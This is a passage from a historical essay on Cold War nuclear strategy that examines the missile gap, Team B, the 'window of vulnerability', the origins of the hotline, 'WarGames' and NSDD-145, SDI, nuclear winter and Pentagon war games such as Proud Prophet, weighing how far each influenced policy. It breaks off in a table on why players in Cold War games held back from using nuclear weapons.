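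Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked at the National Security Council whether the finding about SAC's vulnerability was valid. Eisenhower ordered further studies of air defence, retaliatory forces and shelters, so the panel affected the agenda, but at first it had little effect on decisions. According to the foreword to the congressional edition, it led to a slight rise in defence spending and had no immediate effect on strategic programmes. The Kennedy administration later paid for many of the weapons the panel had wanted, but could not get large sums for shelters.

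### Kahn's imagined wars

Herman Kahn, the RAND analyst who made "scenario" a planning term, had been a consultant to the Gaither panel, according to a magazine introduction to one of his articles. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he examined what would happen if deterrence failed. One table listed outcomes ranging from 2 million dead and an economic recovery in one year to 160 million dead and a recovery that took a century. Kahn wanted readers to see that some of these outcomes were much worse than others, and that a government could influence the outcome by preparing. He also described a series of imagined world wars, from a third in 1951 to an eighth in 1973, to show how quickly new weapons made plans obsolete.

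James Newman, reviewing Kahn's book in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Others thought somebody had to do this work. The book made Kahn famous, but its effect on decisions is hard to separate from other causes. Kennedy asked Congress for shelter money in July 1961, after the book came out, but the Gaither panel had made the same case in 1957 and a crisis over Berlin was under way.

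### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, and in February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production had begun. American intelligence had very little evidence of how many missiles there were or where, so analysts estimated what Soviet factories could produce and what Soviet leaders probably wanted. Many Americans came to believe in a missile gap, a growing Soviet lead in ICBMs.

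Each armed service had an interest in how many missiles the Soviets were thought to have. The Air Force, which would buy most of the American missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1960 tied these figures directly to the surprise-attack scenario. If the Air Force was right, Soviet planners could be highly confident by mid-1961 of severely damaging most of SAC's bases in their first salvo. The CIA's forecast put that date in late 1961.

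The table gives successive estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961. The agencies' separate forecasts come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Estimate | Launchers in mid-1961, unless stated |
|---|---|
| Joint forecast approved in February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
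| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 (in September) |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Later count | 4 |

The last figure is from a CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection. RussianSpaceWeb's *Launch facilities for R-7-based rockets in Plesetsk* lists six launch pads for the first Soviet ICBM, but two became operational only in July 1961, so the two counts agree. Even the September estimate was too high, though far closer than its predecessors. It also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, a range that includes the later count of 91. The joint forecast of February 1960 had been 350 to 450, and the Air Force's had been 640.

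New satellite photographs had ruled out many suspected missile sites. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to wait for a better one. While the American debate was about ICBMs, the Soviet Union had built 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe.

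Senator John Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy knew of the intelligence after July 1960, but that it was uncertain enough for him to side with the Air Force. The election was so close that almost any issue might have decided it, and there is no good way to show that this one did. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. The administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. He was defending his own record, but his statement is unusually direct testimony that the overestimates affected a decision.

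### In defence of the worst case

Wohlstetter and the Gaither panel were right that SAC's bases were easy targets, whatever Soviet leaders intended. The bases were crowded, slow to react and poorly warned. The assumed attack was also plausible, since later estimates give the Soviet Union roughly 400 nuclear weapons in 1956, enough to spare 120 for SAC. Radar and quicker take-offs cost little compared with the bomber force, and they would have been worth having whether the Soviet Union had 50 missiles or 500.

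Soviet secrecy strengthens this defence. Foreigners could not travel freely, American spy planes covered only part of the country, and Khrushchev was lying about his missiles. A government that waited for proof might have received it too late to respond. Szilard had made the same argument for taking seriously a small chance of a German bomb.

Soviet secrecy excuses the estimates of 1957 better than those of 1960. In August 1959 a CIA advisory panel that had expected the Soviet Union to have tested 30 to 40 ICBMs learned that it had tested 25, and concluded that there was no crash programme. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale. Secrecy was also a good reason to protect existing weapons, for example by getting bombers off the ground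 quickly, but it does not follow that the United States needed 1,000 Minutemen. Some of the protective measures were themselves dangerous. Bombers on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 and scattered plutonium.

### Team B and the second alarm

In the 1960s American officials made the opposite mistake. They expected the Soviet Union to settle for fewer ICBMs than the United States, but it passed the American total of 1,054 around 1970 and had about 1,600 by the mid-1970s. Wohlstetter documented the underestimates in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. Critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, thought the CIA had become too trusting. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders known as Team B write rival assessments from the same secret files.

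The best-known panel, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Its members included Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who had helped draft the Gaither Report. That April, Senator William Proxmire had introduced the congressional reprint of the Gaither Report by reminding readers that similar fears were circulating again. The reprint's foreword criticized the "annual notice" that the Soviets were about to overtake the United States.

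Team B's figures proved inaccurate. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but Anne Hessing Cahn, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1993, put the actual number at 235. It found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one that American intelligence had missed. By that reasoning, no observation could count against the threat. An internal review in 1989 found that the CIA's own forecasts had also overestimated the pace of Soviet modernisation since 1974. But the alarm had a factual basis. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 of its largest ICBMs, each able to carry ten warheads, more than enough to aim two at every American silo.

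In articles for *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy* in 1976 and 1977, Nitze set out a scenario that explained why these numbers mattered. In it, the Soviet Union uses part of its force to destroy most American ICBMs in their silos, along with any bombers and submarines caught at their bases, and keeps the rest aimed at American cities. The president still has missiles on submarines at sea, but they are not accurate enough to destroy the remaining Soviet silos. He must either give in or attack Soviet cities, knowing that American cities will be destroyed in return. Nitze thought Soviet leaders might never need to fire, because both sides would know how such a war would go and the Americans would yield in a crisis. During the 1980 campaign and afterwards, Ronald Reagan and his advisers called the years of greatest danger the "window of vulnerability".

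### The arithmetic of an attack on silos

The calculation behind the window assumes that an attacker sends n warheads at each of N silos, and that each warhead independently has a chance p of destroying its target. The expected number of surviving silos is then N × (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 silos, two warheads for each and a p of 0.56, a silo has a 0.44 chance of surviving one warhead and a 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.194, chance of surviving both, so about 194 silos would be expected to survive.

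Small changes in p matter a great deal:

| Chance that one warhead destroys its silo | Silos left after one warhead each | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 600 | 360 | 216 |
| 0.56 | 440 | 194 | 85 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 90 | 27 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 40 | 8 |

The value of p depends on a warhead's reliability, accuracy and explosive power. Suppose that 80 per cent of warheads work, and that a working warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a silo. Then p is 0.56. The standard formula for the 70 per cent figure is 1 − 0.5^(r²), where r is the distance at which the explosion destroys a silo divided by the typical miss distance. If the typical miss is a third larger, p drops to 0.39 and 368 silos survive. If it is a third smaller, p rises to 0.75 and only 64 survive. Nobody in Washington knew Soviet accuracy that well. In 1985 the *National Journal* reported that the CIA had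 lowered its accuracy estimate for the SS-19, one of the two main Soviet silo-attack missiles, and now thought it too inaccurate to attack silos effectively.

The formula also assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. If both warheads for a silo travel on the same missile and that missile fails, neither reaches the silo. With the same 80 and 70 per cent, the chance of survival becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3², or 0.272, and 272 silos survive instead of 194. An attacker could avoid this by using different missiles, but the explosion of one warhead might then destroy or deflect another arriving soon after it, and no country had ever tried to land 2,000 warheads on a schedule.

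The scenario also left out much more important facts about the rest of the war. ICBMs carried less than a quarter of American strategic warheads in 1980, while submarines carried about half, and more than half of the submarines were normally at sea. Some bombers would have escaped. A Soviet ICBM took about half an hour to arrive, so a president might have launched the Minutemen before the warheads landed, and Soviet planners could not have counted on a president to wait. The attack would also have killed civilians. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a strike on the silos alone could kill as many as 20 million Americans, mainly through fallout.

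Nitze knew about the submarines but argued that a president would not dare to use them. His case therefore depends less on the 194 silos than on how two governments would behave after millions of deaths, which cannot be calculated from missile accuracy. In interviews for a Pentagon study published in 1995, former Soviet officers and officials described leaders who feared nuclear war and expected it to be catastrophic. The study concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. The interviewees may have wanted to seem peaceful after losing the Cold War, but their testimony offers little support for the confident attacker in Nitze's story.

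### The MX missile and the Scowcroft Commission

The Air Force's answer to the "window of vulnerability" was the MX, an accurate missile with ten warheads. Work on the MX had begun in the early 1970s, before Team B and Nitze's articles, so they can't have started the programme, but they helped to keep the question of how to base the missile at the centre of debate. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. An attacker who did not know which shelters were empty would have needed 9,200 warheads to aim two at every shelter.

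The plan was expensive, and it was unpopular in both states. Reagan cancelled it in 1981. After Congress rejected his next proposal, to place the silos close together, he appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general. The commission reported in April 1983, two weeks after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against missiles.

Scowcroft's commission accepted that silos were becoming vulnerable but denied that this alone exposed the United States to a disarming attack, because an attacker could not surprise both the ICBMs and the bombers. Soviet submarines could hit bomber bases within about 15 minutes, while Soviet ICBMs needed about 30 to reach the silos. If the Soviets launched both at once, the United States could still fire its ICBMs after the bomber bases were destroyed. If the Soviets delayed the submarine missiles so that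 everything landed together, the bombers would have time to take off.

The commission proposed a small, single-warhead missile for the long run because it would be a less tempting target. In the meantime, it recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, arguing that they would demonstrate national will and threaten Soviet silos in return. Critics pointed out that two Soviet warheads could then destroy ten American ones. Congress paid for 50 MX missiles, and by the end of 1988 the Air Force had installed them all in Minuteman silos in Wyoming.

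## Diaries and memoirs: novels, films and advisers under Kennedy and Reagan

Official files record what Wohlstetter told the Air Force about its bomber bases, but historians need diaries, memoirs and interviews to learn how a president reacted to a film. Participants and later writers have attributed the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a thriller, a presidential directive on computer security to a film about a teenage hacker, Reagan's missile-defence speech to a group of science fiction writers, and Soviet disarmament to a climate model. Dated documents support each claim only in part.

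### "Red Alert" and the hotline

Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer, published "Red Alert" in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant. In the novel, an American general who thinks war with the Soviet Union is inevitable sends his bombers to attack, hoping that his government will have to follow. The two governments bargain at the last minute to prevent a full-scale war.

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, praised the book in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1960 as more thoughtful than any nonfiction on how a war might start. His article, reprinted that December as *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling 1960), argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm is dangerous mainly when leaders believe that whoever strikes first will gain a great advantage. Each side is then afraid to wait and knows that the other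 is too. If both have weapons that can survive an attack, they can take time to find out what happened.

This reasoning led Schelling to defend keeping armed bombers in the air. Such flights might cause more accidents, but a government with part of its force safely airborne would be under less pressure to react to one. He also wanted the two governments to be able to talk quickly in a crisis. One could tell the other that an explosion was accidental, and they could agree on how to stand down together, since neither would want to go first.

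Schelling later credited "Red Alert" with making governments more aware of the value of direct communication. The dates are consistent with some influence, but the idea of a hotline had other sources. Miller (2020) reports in *Nuclear Hotlines* that someone had proposed a direct link by 1958, without success. Schelling's own article cited a February 1960 speech in which Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested exchanging information to prevent dangerous misunderstandings. The website This Day in Quotes gives the credit to the magazine editor Jess Gorkin.

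The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a much better explanation for the decision to set up a direct link. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive, and Kennedy's advisers had to deal with two contradictory letters from Moscow. The United States formally proposed the link on 12 December, and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June, and a teletype line went into service on 30 August. Earlier arms control talks had made no progress, and the novel had already been on sale for four years, so it is hard to credit the novel with this speed.

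Schelling's influence on the wording is more plausible. The American proposal was part of a paper on reducing the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication", and it warned that a mistaken assessment in a crisis could lead to a rapid and disproportionate response. Schelling had made that argument in 1960, but by 1962 other strategists and officials were making it too.

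Stanley Kubrick's film of the novel, "Dr. Strangelove", cannot have contributed to the hotline. It opened on 29 January 1964, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Dr. Strangelove* (2018), five months after the hotline began working. In the film's best-known scene, an American president telephones a drunken Soviet premier, which may be why people connect the film with the hotline. Schelling's effect on the film is easier to establish. A British newspaper, the *Observer*, reprinted his article, and Kubrick read it there before contacting George, according to Isegoria's *The Genesis of Dr. Strangelove*. Schelling then spent an afternoon and evening with Kubrick, George and two other nuclear theorists, trying to update a plot that depended on bombers for an age of missiles. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," he recalled in an interview quoted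 by Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005). They decided that it required a madman in the Air Force, and Kubrick and George turned the story into a comedy, though Schelling had hoped for a serious film.

Schelling expected quick contact to calm a crisis, but it has not always done so. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the US and Soviet governments exchanged 20 hotline messages. President Lyndon Johnson assured Moscow in some of his that he too wanted a ceasefire, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten military action. Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

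### "WarGames" and computer security

In "WarGames", a teenager breaks into a computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, did much of their research in 1979. Lasker lived near RAND and asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist there, whether the plot was possible. Ware said it was, because officers left a way into the system so they could work from home at weekends. Lasker describes the conversation in MEL Magazine's oral history, *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*. Ware had already published a paper on the security of shared computers in 1967 and chaired a Pentagon study of the problem that reported in 1970.

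Lasker's parents were old friends of the Reagans, and he arranged for the president to see the film. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the Reagan Library's official log, confirms that Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. It also lists a meeting with congressional leaders about arms talks on 8 June. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot at a meeting, usually dated to that day, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Kaplan writes that Vessey answered a week later that things were "much worse than you think".

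The log gives times and names, so it cannot confirm what Reagan asked. Even Kaplan's versions differ slightly, with Vessey referring to "the problem" in Kaplan's book and "the situation" in Kaplan (2016), a newspaper article. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that weekend covers horse riding, a thunderstorm and a steak cooked on hot coals, but not the film. He did sometimes write about films, noting in October that "The Day After", a television drama in which a nuclear attack destroys Lawrence, Kansas, had "left me greatly depressed". But he left many things out of his diary, so the omission is only weak evidence against Kaplan's story.

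Kaplan writes that Reagan's question led, through memos and working groups, to NSDD-145, a directive that Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The directive warned that computers and telecommunications were open to interception and unauthorised access, and it put the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping service, in charge of their security.

Much of this work had begun before the film. In 1976 President Gerald Ford ordered planning to protect private telephone traffic with the NSA's help (Federation of American Scientists, *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications*, 2012). President Carter issued another directive on telecommunications in 1977, which NSDD-145 later replaced. In 1981 the Pentagon opened a computer security centre at the NSA, which published its main standard in August 1983, too soon after the film's release to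 be a response.

Donald Latham, NSDD-145's main author, was a Pentagon official and former NSA analyst. He knew that the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he reasoned that others could do the same to the United States. He was also a friend of Ware, who had sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board. Ware's warning reached Reagan through "WarGames", and Vessey passed Reagan's question to Latham. The film probably interested the president in a problem that Latham already wanted to solve. It may well have sped up the directive, but there is little sign that it shaped the contents.

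Congress had another reason to act after newspapers reported in the summer of 1983 that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Committees showed clips from "WarGames" at hearings on computer crime, and in 1984 Congress passed the first federal law against hacking. The hearings are contemporary evidence that legislators used the film to explain the problem, but they don't show that legislators would have ignored the break-ins without it.

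Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to NSDD-145 giving an intelligence agency such power over civilian computers. The Computer Security Act of 1987 reversed part of the directive by transferring responsibility for unclassified civilian government systems to the National Bureau of Standards, in the Commerce Department. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) treats this kind of dispute as part of a longer conflict between the Defense and Commerce departments. Congress and the White House fought over which agency should prevent the kind of break-in that "WarGames" had dramatised, a question the film did not address.

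Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, told MEL Magazine that films did not change Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, but he accepted that this one had stayed on the president's mind. His denial is compatible with Kaplan's account, since a film could reinforce Reagan's existing dislike of nuclear weapons and still prompt a new question about computers.

### The science fiction writers and the missile shield

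Ten days after Reagan's inauguration in January 1981, about 30 writers, engineers, astronauts and space enthusiasts met for a weekend at the novelist Larry Niven's house near Los Angeles. Jerry Pournelle, a science fiction writer who had contributed to Reagan's speeches as governor of California, organised the meeting. The group called itself the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy, and its report that spring presented space as the solution to many American problems, including the threat of nuclear war.

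On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to find a way of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The novelist Robert Heinlein, a member of the council, wrote in a private 1985 letter that "endless effort by a mere handful of us" had led to the speech. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) goes further, asserting that Reagan took language directly from the council's reports.

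Pournelle said that Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, passed the council's report to the president. If so, it reached him two years before the speech. But *Forces of darkness and light*, in The Space Review, quotes the historian Peter Westwick as finding "no contemporary evidence" that the council had a direct part in the change of policy. The shared wording is weak evidence of the council's influence, because a 1978 book on space settlement had already predicted that lasers in space would make long-range missiles "totally obsolete", and a magazine used "obsolete" in the same way in 1981. Reagan or his speechwriters could have picked up the term almost anywhere in this debate.

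The idea also has an older history in Reagan's circle. His secretary of state, George Shultz, recounts much of it in his memoir, reprinted by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | The physicist Edward Teller briefs Governor Reagan on missile defence | Teller's later account to Shultz |
| July 1979 | Reagan visits NORAD and learns that it can track a missile but not stop it | An adviser's later account |
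| Summer 1979 | The adviser, Martin Anderson, proposes a "protective missile system" | Campaign memorandum |
| July 1980 | The Republican Party promises research on missile defence | Party platform |
| January 1981 | The Citizens' Advisory Council first meets | Its members' newsletter and report |
| September 1981 | A White House group discusses moving from offence to defence | Anderson's notes |
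| September 1982 | Teller describes nuclear-powered lasers to Reagan | Reagan's diary |
| February 1983 | The Joint Chiefs encourage Reagan to pursue missile defence | Reagan's diary and participants' accounts |

Anderson's memorandum and the party platform both predate the council, so it cannot have introduced Reagan to missile defence.

Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, has a stronger claim. After Teller visited him, Reagan (1982) wrote in his diary of an "exciting idea" for using nuclear weapons with lasers to destroy enemy missiles in flight. But Teller had struggled to get that meeting, and Westwick (2008), in *Remembering Reagan and SDI*, notes that he had been frustrated by his lack of personal access until then. Reagan also disliked that Teller's plan needed a nuclear explosion to power the laser.

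The best evidence on timing points to a lunch Reagan had with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 11 February 1983. He wrote that day that "out of it came a super idea", research on a weapon that could make nuclear weapons obsolete. The lunch was mostly about the MX missile. Congress had just rejected another plan for basing it, which gave the chiefs and White House officials a reason to look for an alternative to more missiles. According to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*, Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, had prepared for the discussion with Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy. McFarlane later told Shultz that he had been less interested in whether a shield would work than in getting Moscow's attention in arms talks.

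The chiefs had not expected Reagan to announce anything so soon, and some early drafts alarmed them. By Reagan's account, he and his staff worked on the speech for about 72 hours, up to the deadline. The decision to make the idea public and present it as a way out of nuclear deterrence seems to have been largely his.

The council probably affected policy less directly. Westwick counts space enthusiasts among the people who prepared the public for missile defence, beginning with a 1976 article about lasers in space. Daniel Graham, a retired general who lobbied for a shield and took part in the White House group, hired some of his staff from their movement. Lowell Wood, a weapons scientist and protégé of Teller's, attended the council's first meeting, according to L5 News' *Space, The Crucial Frontier*. But people like Wood had other routes to the White House, so any influence they had on Reagan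 may not have come through the council.

The vision failed as a forecast. The government spent $26 billion on SDI in its first ten years without building the shield. Reagan had said it might take 20 years or more, but no country has a defence that could stop a large attack by modern missiles.

### Nuclear winter

Seven months after Reagan's speech, scientists offered another reason to escape from nuclear deterrence. Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere. Sagan, an astronomer famous from television, described the results in the magazine *Parade* in October 1983. The group's paper, "Nuclear Winter", appeared in *Science* that December, and people soon called it TTAPS after their initials.

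TTAPS listed the targets and explosive yields in several imagined wars, estimated the smoke and dust from each, and calculated how long the particles would stay in the air. It then used the results in a simple climate model, which treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and calculated the temperature at each height. In many wars of several thousand megatons, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities could bring freezing temperatures in summer. But the model had no winds, seasons or oceans, and because oceans hold a great deal of heat, it exaggerated the cooling in many places.

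Sagan drew the political conclusions in *Foreign Affairs* that winter. He argued that there might be a threshold, very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war would risk climatic catastrophe. A country that launched a large first strike could therefore destroy itself even if the enemy never fired back. The two superpowers had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons, and Sagan wanted them to cut their arsenals below the threshold. His argument undermined Nitze's scenario of a confident Soviet attack, although an attack on remote missile silos would burn fewer cities and produce less smoke.

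In 1986, also in *Foreign Affairs*, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model that included winds and a better treatment of the oceans. They found much milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn", and saw no scientific basis for a sharp threshold. They still thought the effects on farming could be very serious.

American officials noticed the theory of nuclear winter but did not change policy. In an interview with the *New York Times* in February 1985, Reagan compared nuclear winter with the cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the 19th century. The following month the Pentagon told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and for SDI, although Sagan had meant the theory as an argument for deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

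Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that March, later gave the theory much more credit. In a 2000 interview he recalled that models by Russian and American scientists had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be, and called this knowledge "a great stimulus to us". Soviet researchers had run their own model in 1983, so he could have learned of the danger from scientists he trusted. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and the following year he and Reagan agreed to eliminate their shorter- and intermediate-range ground-launched missiles.

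Gorbachev also had other reasons to want disarmament. Military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, and he needed better relations with the West. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, he told Soviet television viewers that it showed what nuclear war would mean, but he had already made his proposal by then. His testimony is good evidence that nuclear winter troubled him, but he did not say that he would have acted differently without that concern.

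In early 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, which tested part of the theory. Sagan had warned on television that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Persian Gulf region by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, and it did not disrupt farming in South Asia. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995) Sagan listed the prediction among his mistakes. The mistake did not settle what a nuclear war would do, because a burning city could produce a far larger and hotter column of smoke than oil fires scattered across a desert.

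Height matters because rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, while soot in the stratosphere can stay there for years. The quantity matters too. A gram of fine black soot blocks roughly five square metres of sunlight, so the share of direct sunlight that gets through is about e^(−5m), where m is the grams of soot above each square metre of ground. Spread evenly around the Earth, 150 million tonnes of soot is 0.29 grams per square metre and lets through about 23 per cent of direct sunlight. Five million tonnes lets through 95 per cent. If a twentieth of that smaller amount reached the stratosphere, it would block about a quarter of one per cent.

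Modern models have largely revived the theory of nuclear winter for a major war. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov calculated that 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the planet by an average of 7 to 8 °C for several years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than five billion people could starve after such a war between the United States and Russia. Climate models mostly give similar results for the effects of soot once it is in the stratosphere, but researchers dispute how much would get there.

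At Los Alamos in 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and concluded that very little soot would rise high enough to cool the world significantly. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulation used a suburban area with too little to burn. In 2017, sunlight heated the smoke from large forest fires in Canada and lifted it higher into the stratosphere, which provided some evidence for one step in the theory. No experiment can safely reproduce a burning modern city, so estimates still depend on how much fuel cities contain and how fiercely it would burn. A scientific panel created by the UN General Assembly is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

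### Why memoirs favour a single cause

A film screening on a single evening makes a better story than the years of committee work that preceded NSDD-145, and few of the people who did that work have had readers for their memoirs. Witnesses also know their own part best. Lasker could describe how he got "WarGames" to Reagan, but he did not know what Latham was doing at the Pentagon.

Pride and embarrassment affect what people remember or choose to tell. Heinlein's claim about SDI credited him with shaping history. McCray (2013), in *The Right(wing) Stuff*, rejects the claim for lack of proof, but also observes that former White House officials would naturally resist the suggestion that science fiction writers had influenced them. Their denials therefore need as much checking as boasts do.

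Even a witness with no such motive may simplify. Shultz wrote that the truth about SDI's origin was simple, because "the vision came from Ronald Reagan". But the same chapter of his memoir describes Teller's briefing, Anderson's memorandum, the White House group and the encouragement from the Joint Chiefs. Later writers often shorten such accounts further and leave out the rival causes. Repetition can also look like confirmation. New America and MEL Magazine both tell the story of Reagan's question about "WarGames", but they both take it from Kaplan's book.

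Several people can also each claim too much without lying, because an event that depended on five things would not have happened if any one of them had been missing. An official who worked out how a hotline would operate and a diplomat who waited for Khrushchev's messages in October 1962 could both truthfully say that their experience had been essential, but each would be wrong to call it the cause.

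## Exercise records: war games from nuclear crises to AI

War games often leave better records than real crises. Note-takers write down the players' decisions as they happen, so historians depend less on what people remember years later. Governments have also been fairly willing to release these notes because the decisions were never real. However, the players' decisions partly reflect the choices of whoever wrote the scenario.

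### How a seminar war game works

Most games for senior officials are seminar games, in which players sit around a table and talk. The designers write a starting situation, usually a briefing on a crisis that has already begun, and divide the players into teams, often Blue for the United States and Red for its opponent. In each move, which may represent a few hours or several weeks, a team discusses the news and writes down what it wants to do. A control group then decides what happens, plays any country that has no team, and prepares the next briefing. After the last move, everybody meets for a debrief, where the players explain their choices and the organisers look for lessons.

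The designers' assumptions enter at every stage. The starting situation makes a crisis certain, however unlikely it would be in reality. If the designers supply a list of options, players tend to choose from it. The control group decides whether an attack works or an enemy backs down, often based only on its members' judgement. In Millennium Challenge, a huge American military exercise in 2002, the retired general who commanded the enemy side sank much of the US fleet with missiles and small boats. Thousands of people still had their own parts of the exercise to carry out, so the control group put the ships back and restricted what he could do next. As a result, the rest of the game could no longer test whether the fleet would survive.

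The results of a war game also depend on who plays it. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND developed some of the first political-military games. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Both groups were studying the same rivalry, so an official who saw only one group's results could have formed a confident but badly incomplete idea of how a nuclear crisis would go.

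### Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in secret in June 1983, is the game most often said to have changed American war plans. Thomas Schelling, the economist who had praised "Red Alert", had wanted a game of this kind since the Kennedy administration. In November 1981 he discussed it with the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who agreed. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes what happened next, relying mostly on Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, and Phillip Karber, who helped to create it.

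Several hundred people took part. Blue followed NATO's existing doctrine, which was to defend with conventional forces, then escalate deliberately, and finally launch a general nuclear attack. Red followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the most important American decisions through stand-ins. Weinberger thought players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, and feared a leak would alarm Moscow. Schelling directed the control group.

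The war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, which NATO took four days to trace. Warsaw Pact armies then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet side replied in kind, and both sides moved on to larger weapons. Each explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. With Western Europe and Poland in ruins, Weinberger followed the doctrine to its last stage and ordered a general nuclear attack, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

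Bracken writes that Weinberger and Vessey immediately rejected many strategic concepts as irresponsible or beyond American capabilities. These included launching missiles on warning of an attack and using nuclear weapons early in a war. They also dropped the assumption that Soviet leaders would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike.

For now, the claim that the game affected decisions depends mainly on two men who worked on it, and there is little public evidence to check it against. The Pentagon has released the after-action report, but with heavy redactions and without the findings. NATO kept its 1967 strategy, including the option of using nuclear weapons first, until 1991, and American presidents have kept the option of launching on warning. The secret war plans could have changed while these policies stayed the same, and Weinberger may have become more cautious in ways that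 would not appear in official doctrine.

The lesson about Soviet behaviour is weaker still. Pentagon staff and American intelligence analysts played the Soviet side, so their refusal to stop after a limited strike shows what American experts expected of Soviet leaders. That expectation may have been a good guess, but a game without Soviet players could not confirm it.

### What players did with nuclear weapons

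Proud Prophet's players reached nuclear war by carrying out plans that already provided for it. In earlier games, players with more freedom were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses declassified records to study why senior American officials decided against nuclear attacks in Cold War games. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019) gives the counts from the 26 games Pauly studied, which the government held between 1958 and 1972.

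| Reason the players gave for restraint | Number of games |
|---|---|
| Deterrence: the enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality: the weapons would not help militarily | 9 |
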